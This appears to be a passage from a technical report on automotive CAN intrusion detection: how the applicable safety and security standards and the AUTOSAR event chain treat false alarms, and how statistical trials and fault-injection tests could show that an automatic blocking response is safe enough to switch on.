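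The method in ISO 21448 works well for an intrusion detector. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness, and sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For a device that blocks messages, one known hazardous scenario is an emergency stop that produces payloads missing from the training recordings. Engineers can add such stops to the training data or forbid blocking while the driver brakes hard. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to find, and the standard calls for test driving and simulation until the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion the developers set beforehand.

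ISO 21448 was written for functions that need to understand the car's surroundings, mainly driver assistance and automated driving, and it excludes security threats. An intrusion detector monitors a bus instead of the road, and its purpose is security, so a manufacturer could reasonably argue that the standard does not apply. The manufacturer should still use the standard's method, because no other document on the list describes a false alarm as accurately.

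ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, adds guidance for machine learning. It applies to AI elements whose errors could contribute to a hazard, and covers the choice and quality of training data, safety requirements for the model, the argument that the remaining errors are acceptable, and monitoring after release. A detector connected to a blocking device would fall within its scope because the detector's errors could stop a safety-related message, while a detector that only writes to a log would largely fall outside it. The specification does not set an acceptable false alarm rate, so developers have to derive one from the hazard.

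### The AUTOSAR event chain

AUTOSAR has also specified how a car should collect and report security events. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Intrusion Detection System* (2025), part of release R25-11, describes a chain from a sensor in an ECU to analysts at the manufacturer:

1. A security sensor is any software that can report something suspicious, such as a communication module that rejects a message with a wrong authentication tag, or a CAN detector that the manufacturer adds.
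2. The sensor reports a security event, which has a type and optionally a time, a count and context data, such as the bytes of the suspect frame.
3. The intrusion detection system manager, a module in the ECU, buffers the event and passes it through a filter chain.
4. An event that passes all the filters becomes a qualified security event. The manager stores it in a separate memory, sends it on, or both.
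5. The intrusion detection system reporter gathers qualified events from the car's ECUs, typically adds information such as the car's position, and can forward them to the operations centre.
6. Analysts at the operations centre examine the events and help to counter the threat.

The filter chain can contain four kinds of filter. A machine state filter ignores events while the ECU is in certain states, which could suppress false alarms during a workshop visit. A sampling filter forwards only some of the events that occur very often. An aggregation filter merges many events into one and records how many there were, and a threshold filter forwards events only if more than a set number occur within a set interval.

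Suppose a detector wrongly flags a brake message 100 times a second during a three-second emergency stop. Without filters, the operations centre gets 300 reports. Aggregating over one second reduces these to three reports, each with a count of 100. A threshold of five alerts a second would remove isolated errors but not this burst, so analysts would still have to work out that the alerts are false.

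The filters also add a delay, up to a second in this example if the manager reports the merged event at the end of each interval. The manufacturer can set an event type to bypass the filters, but then every error passes. The design suits reporting much better than urgent response.

### Whether AUTOSAR includes reactions

AUTOSAR's requirements document is based on nine use cases: collecting events, filtering them, storing them, forwarding them, giving access to stored records, changing settings during operation, updating the configuration, protecting the configuration and protecting the data. None involves reacting to an attack. AUTOSAR defines an intrusion detection system as a security control that detects and processes security events, and it leaves mitigation to the experts at the operations centre. It does not specify the reporter, so each manufacturer designs its own.

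Nothing stops a manufacturer from attaching a reaction to the chain. Since 2024 the version for the more powerful computers in a car has included a "QualifiedEventsReceiver", as the change history in AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager for Adaptive Platform* (2025) records. Its apparent purpose is to pass qualified events to other software, and a program that switches off a function could be one of the recipients. The message format in AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Protocol* (2025) shows what such a program would have to work with:

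| Field | Size |
|---|---|
| Protocol version and options | 8 bits |
| Identifiers of the manager and the sensor | 16 bits |
| Type of event | 16 bits |
| Count | 16 bits |
| Reserved | 8 bits |
| Time, context data and authenticator | optional, in addition |

The mandatory fields take up 64 bits, the full payload of one classic CAN frame, which leaves no room for the event's authentication tag, called the authenticator. A manufacturer that wants to save bandwidth may therefore send events over CAN without the authenticator, and any intruder on that bus could forge them. Forged events are a nuisance in a log, but a manufacturer that adds automatic reactions should make the authenticator compulsory.

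The format also has no field for the probability that an event reflects a real attack. The version for ordinary ECUs gained a severity rating in 2024, according to AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager* (2024), but severity expresses how bad an event would be, and the break-even rule needs the probability as well. Manufacturers can use the type field as a substitute. Half of its 65,536 values are free for them to use, so they can give separate types to a failed authentication, an unlisted ID and a high anomaly score, and allow automatic action only for the types backed by strong evidence.

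### One blocked brake message

Suppose a device on the chassis bus uses a learned detector to flag frames and destroys them. During an emergency stop, the detector flags a genuine brake-pressure frame from the brake ECU. The device keeps destroying the retransmitted copies until the brake ECU goes bus-off, and the stability control loses the wheel speeds as well.

| Document | If a forged brake message gets through | If the device blocks the genuine one |
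|---|---|---|
| Regulation 155 | A risk that the manufacturer must assess and treat | Not a risk by definition, unless an intruder provoked it |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | A threat scenario with a high safety impact | A matter to raise with the safety engineers |
| ISO 26262 | Outside its main scope, since an attack is not a fault | A hazard with an ASIL, but without a method for rating the classifier's errors |
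| ISO 21448 | Excluded | The best description of the error, in a standard written for other functions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Outside its main scope | Covered if the detector can contribute to a hazard, without a numerical limit |
| AUTOSAR | An event, if a sensor notices it | An event, if the device reports what it destroyed |

Security engineers work mainly in the middle column and safety engineers in the last one. A company could satisfy both sets of documents without ever comparing the two errors. The break-even rule compares them, but no regulation or standard on the list prescribes it or an equivalent.

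The documents also lead to conflicting designs. A safety engineer who finds that the device could cause an ASIL D hazard might add a small, conventionally written program that enforces the three-copy limit described earlier. The brake message would then arrive less than a millisecond late, which meets the safety goal, but a forged message would get through just as quickly. The limit would make the device acceptable under ISO 26262 but remove most of the protection that justified it under ISO/SAE 21434. Designers can probably avoid this conflict for brake messages by leaving the learned detector passive and blocking only on strong evidence, such as a failed authentication tag.

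Updating the detector creates another conflict. After the emergency stop, the manufacturer would want to retrain the detector and quickly send the new version to every car, and Regulation 155 requires it to deal with threats in a reasonable time. But the new model may make new mistakes, so ISO 26262 requires an analysis of the change and fresh tests before release. Regulation 155 also requires the manufacturer to notify the approval authority of changes that affect the vehicle type's technical performance in cybersecurity, and the authority may demand a further test report. Retraining a passive detector is much less risky, because a bad update would at worst produce a flood of useless reports.

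## Showing that a response is safe enough to switch on

Since no standard or regulation limits how often a defence may act wrongly, the manufacturer has to set the limit itself and then show that its cars stay within it. This is hard because the errors that matter are rare and the worst of them happen in moving cars. A sensible programme gathers the evidence in an order that keeps the risk low:

1. Run the detector and the response logic in ordinary cars, with no power to act.
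2. Log every action the system would have taken.
3. Replay those actions in simulation and on a test bench with real ECUs.
4. Inject false alarms deliberately, including at the worst moments.
5. Switch on the mildest responses first, in a few cars.

### Running the response without power to act

Office networks have long used this approach. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from NIST, the US standards institute, describes products with a simulation mode that suppresses every preventive action and records when one would have happened. The guide advises starting with a few sensors that have prevention switched off, because many false positives recur across sensors. Cars of one model running the same software should be at least as alike as those sensors, so a few dozen can expose the common errors before a larger trial.

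In a car, engineers can physically prevent the intrusion detection device from acting by leaving its transmit line unconnected, so that no software fault can put an error frame on the bus. Each log entry should hold the flagged frame, the action the system chose, how long that action would have lasted, the car's speed and braking, the software versions and several seconds of surrounding bus traffic. Attacks are so rare that engineers can count every logged action as wrong unless an investigation finds an intruder.

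A passive device's log doesn't show the full consequences of acting on its alerts, because the device leaves the traffic undisturbed. If it flags one brake frame, the frame still arrives and the log gains one entry. An active device might have destroyed that frame and 31 retransmitted copies, which would have put the brake ECU into bus-off. Engineers therefore have to simulate the error counters and the receivers' time-outs for each logged action to find out what it would have done.

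### How many clean hours are enough

If wrong actions occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(none in T hours) = e^(−λT)

This probability falls to 5% when λ = −ln(0.05) / T, or about 3/T. After T hours without a wrong action, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate of wrong actions is below 3/T. To show that a response acts wrongly less than once in 100,000 hours, they need 300,000 hours without a wrong action. That would take 34 years with one car driven day and night, or 300 days with 1,000 cars driven an hour a day. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies the same formula to failures of self-driving cars and adds a safety factor of two, which would double the hours.

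A wrong action during the trial doesn't end it, but it raises the number of hours needed:

| Wrong actions in the trial | Hours needed to show a rate below 1 per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1,051,000 |

The company should fix the length of the trial in advance. If the true rate is exactly one event per 100,000 hours, a 300,000-hour trial will record no events 5% of the time. A company that ran ten such trials and reported the best one would have a 40% chance of reporting a trial with no events.

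The formula also assumes that the trial resembles later driving. Ten thousand cars driven for an hour a day reach 300,000 hours in a month, but a trial in July would provide no evidence about driving on ice. Since false alarms cluster in unusual conditions, engineers should apply the rule to each condition separately. If 1% of the hours were on snow or ice, 300,000 clean hours would include only 3,000 in those conditions, and would show only that the rate in them is below one per 1,000 hours. For emergency stops, counting stops makes more sense than counting hours, and 3,000 stops without a wrong action would put the rate below one in 1,000 stops.

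### Injecting false alarms on purpose

A trial with no wrong actions shows that they are rare, but not what happens when one occurs. Engineers can find that out by deliberately triggering the response when nothing is wrong.

*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes a suitable test bench, although the paper is about component faults. The bench connects a real ECU, a physical steering wheel and pedals to a simulated car over a CAN bus, and its software alters CAN signals in real time without changing the ECU. Testers record a fault-free "golden run", repeat it with a fault, and compare the two. A wrongly blocked message has the same effect on the receiving ECU as any other missing message, so the method applies directly to false alarms. If a false alarm blocked messages during an emergency stop, the comparison would give the extra stopping distance.

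Forcing the response measures the harm from a false alarm but bypasses the detector. A second kind of injection test should include the detector, using harmless frames altered to provoke an alert, as Hossain and Moriano did with recorded traffic. This measures how easily an intruder could cause a false alarm.

Separating the two quantities saves an enormous amount of driving:

harmful wrong actions per hour = wrong actions per hour × share of wrong actions that cause harm

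If test vehicles drive 300,000 hours without a false alarm, the false-alarm rate is below 1 per 100,000 hours with 95% confidence. If 3,000 injected false alarms cause no harm, the chance that a false alarm causes harm is below 1 in 1,000, also with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two bounds puts the rate of harmful false alarms below 1 per 100 million hours, with at least 90% confidence because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. Showing this by driving alone would take 300 million hours.

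The shortcut works only if the injected alarms happen in the same situations as the real ones. Three thousand injections on a straight, dry test track would show little if the detector's errors come during skids. Engineers can use the passive log to choose when to inject alarms, picking situations where it recorded a wrong action or where a harmless frame scored just below the threshold.

### What to measure

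| Measurement | How to obtain it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions per hour, for each vehicle state | Passive log, split by speed, braking, weather, parking, and workshop visits | A detector that is reliable on average but errs during emergency stops |
| Time to restore the blocked function | Bench, from the false alarm to the first normal output | A function that returns only after the driver restarts the car |
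| Effect on other messages from the same ECU | Bench, by counting late and missing messages and reading error counters | Wheel speeds that disappear because the device destroyed a status report |
| Driver response | Driving simulator, then a closed track | Drivers who brake or steer abruptly when assistance stops |

The restoration time should be measured until the function works again, since a message can return well before the function that depends on it. A brake controller that has switched to its fallback may stay in fallback until it has received valid messages for some time, or until the next ignition cycle.

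Driver tests need participants who don't expect the failure, because someone who has just read that the lane keeping will switch off holds the wheel more firmly than someone who has relied on it for an hour.

### A pass or fail example

Suppose a manufacturer wants the steering ECU to ignore steering requests from other ECUs for five seconds after an alert. In the earlier break-even calculation, this response was worthwhile if there were fewer than about 500 false alarms per million car-hours, or one in 2,000 hours. The results here are invented, as are the losses and attack rate used to calculate that limit.

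| Criterion | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions in all driving | Below 1 per 2,000 hours with 95% confidence | 4 in 20,000 hours, so below 1 per 2,185 | Pass |
| Wrong actions in roadworks | Below 1 per 500 hours with 95% confidence | 3 in 400 hours, so only below 1 per 52 | Fail |
| Time to restore lane keeping | Under 6 seconds in 300 injected alarms | Longest 5.4 seconds | Pass |
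| Other messages | None missing, no rise in any error counter | None missing, no rise | Pass |
| Driver response | No car leaves its lane in 60 simulator drives | None left | Pass |

The response fails, although its overall rate of wrong actions is acceptable. Even 400 hours in roadworks without a wrong action would not have been enough, because showing a rate below one per 500 hours takes 1,500 such hours. The manufacturer could disable the response in roadworks, leaving one wrong action in 19,600 hours. But it would be making that exception after seeing the results, so it should confirm the new rate on new drives.

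Sixty simulator drives without a lane departure show only that fewer than about 5% of false alarms cause one. The break-even calculation assumed one crash per 1,000 false alarms, and confirming that rate directly would take about 3,000 drives. Measuring how far each car drifted would give more information from the same 60 drives than counting departures.

### Switching on the mildest responses first

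The manufacturer should first enable responses that do little harm when wrong, such as ignoring a frame that fails authentication. It should let a learned detector's alerts trigger the destruction of frames last, if at all.

At each stage, some cars should act on alerts while others run the same software without acting. Once a device blocks a message, engineers cannot observe what the car would have done with it, so they need the passive cars for comparison. If the active cars log more brake faults or workshop visits, the response is probably the cause, even if no one has traced a particular incident to it.

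Besides the time limit and the cap on repetitions described earlier, an active response needs a remote switch that lets the manufacturer make the whole fleet passive. The car has to authenticate that command, because an intruder would also want to use it.

### Why an update can void the evidence

*Certified Control* (2021) points out that statistical evidence from miles driven becomes invalid as soon as the code changes. The problem is worse for a learned detector, because retraining can change its decision on any frame, including those it used to classify correctly. Updating another ECU can also change the detector's decisions, for example by giving a message a new cycle time. With 1,000 cars, a manufacturer that retrains every month could never accumulate 300,000 clean hours on a single version.

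Some of the evidence can remain usable after a change of detector if the cars save their traffic. At 2,000 frames a second and 16 bytes per frame, an hour takes up about 115 megabytes and 300,000 hours about 35 terabytes, a modest amount for a carmaker. Engineers can run a new detector over these recordings in days by using many computers in parallel. The recordings must stay out of the training data, and engineers should not tune successive versions against them until one happens to pass. Old recordings also can't show how a detector will perform if the traffic changes. In that case, the new version should run passively in the cars while the old one continues to act, if it still works with the new traffic.

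Engineers can also argue that a small change to a well-tested system doesn't erase the earlier evidence of its safety, so they need less new testing. RAND, a US research organisation, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they were as safe as human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reduces that figure to about 69 million with a conservative Bayesian method, which gives credit for evidence gathered before the road test. The size of the reduction depends on how strong the earlier evidence is, and for a retrained neural network, evidence about the previous version is probably weak.

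### What published tests have covered

Published work on automotive detectors falls far short of this programme. Corbett, Basic and colleagues (2017), in *A Testing Framework Architecture Concept for Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, attributed the shortfall to a lack of tools for generating realistic harmless and malicious traffic. Test benches have improved since then, but few tests include a response.

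PwC Consulting's *新たなサイバー攻撃手法と対策技術に関する調査* (2020), a study for a Japanese government programme on automated driving, reports one of the few public tests of a commercial detector. The testers connected a detector from the Israeli company Arilou to PASTA, a portable bench with four ECUs and a simulator. It raised no false alarms in 10 minutes of normal running, which by the 3/T rule shows only that the false-alarm rate was below 18 an hour. It then detected all 1,000 injected messages in each of several attacks.

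The test bench's ECUs sent their messages at slightly irregular intervals, so the testers widened the timing tolerance by a factor of 2.5 to avoid false alarms. With that setting, they could expect the detector to register only 400 of 1,000 suppressed throttle messages, and it registered 389. In another test, the detector flagged messages from a genuine ECU that was repeating a forged value it had received. The testers reasonably accepted this as correct detection, but a device that destroyed flagged messages would have attacked the genuine ECU. The report concludes that tests should also cover response and recovery.

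The programme's final summary, PwC Consulting's *Research of New Cyberattack Techniques and Countermeasure Technologies* (2023), presents basic test cases and checks them with products from Arilou and the German company ETAS. Of the 22 detection cases, 20 check that the detector finds an attack and two check that it raises no alert when there is no attack. A typical case replays recorded driving at constant speed, injects speed messages of 141, 142 and 143 km/h for a car limited to 140, and requires exactly three alerts. The remaining cases cover logging and notification, and none tests a blocking response. The project assumed the tests would run on simulations and small benches because a full vehicle bench costs more.

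Hardware for testing responses exists. *FAV-NSS* (Li, Khandelwal and Shanker, 2025) describes four ECUs and a CAN bus built on a single FPGA, with a node that replays public recordings or injects attacks while the system logs the ECUs' internal signals. One ECU handles both brake and collision sensors, so an engineer could destroy its brake frames and see whether its collision messages stop too. The paper's own case study compared two positions for the same neural-network detector, and placing it next to the CAN controller instead of attaching it to the ECU's processor cut the detection delay by a factor of 6.3.

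Evidence from production vehicles is mostly private. The University of Michigan's transportation institute developed intrusion detection tests and applied them to production vehicles, with $409,849 from Hyundai's American technical centre, but the final report will not be public, according to the US Transportation Research Board's record *Anomaly/Intrusion Detection*. Kalli Valappil and colleagues propose a design for automatic reactions but leave what they call "reaction safety" on a real ECU to future work.

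### What commercial products say they block

Several companies sell attack prevention for CAN, and they mostly describe it as protection against floods and misused IDs. PlaxidityX says its *CAN Protection* detects anomalies in IDs, signals, timing and diagnostics, but it describes prevention only for common attack methods "such as denial of service and brute force". The company says the product is already on the road. PlaxidityX was formerly called Argus, and PwC Consulting reported in 2020 that Argus used deterministic rules drawn from its penetration tests instead of a machine-learning model.

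The chipmaker NXP sells secure transceivers of the kind described earlier. According to NXP's *Secure HS-CAN Transceiver with Standby Mode*, the TJA1152 chip detects and contains both flooding by its own ECU and messages whose ID does not belong to that ECU. NXP's *CAN NETWORK TJA1153 OVERVIEW* says that the related TJA1153 uses lists of permitted and blocked IDs, invalidates a malicious message in real time and cuts off the compromised node.

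A short test can find mistakes in a transceiver's list of IDs, as it can with a gateway's list, provided that during the test each ECU sends every message it will ever need to send, including those for workshop visits and software updates. The flood limit needs more driving data because an ECU's peak traffic depends on how people use the car. The false-alarm injection is still necessary to find out how the car copes when the transceiver cuts off a genuine ECU.

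PwC Consulting quoted Arilou's 2020 website as advertising 100% detection, zero false positives and zero delay. A buyer should ask any vendor making such a claim how many hours of ordinary driving it is based on and which software version was used.
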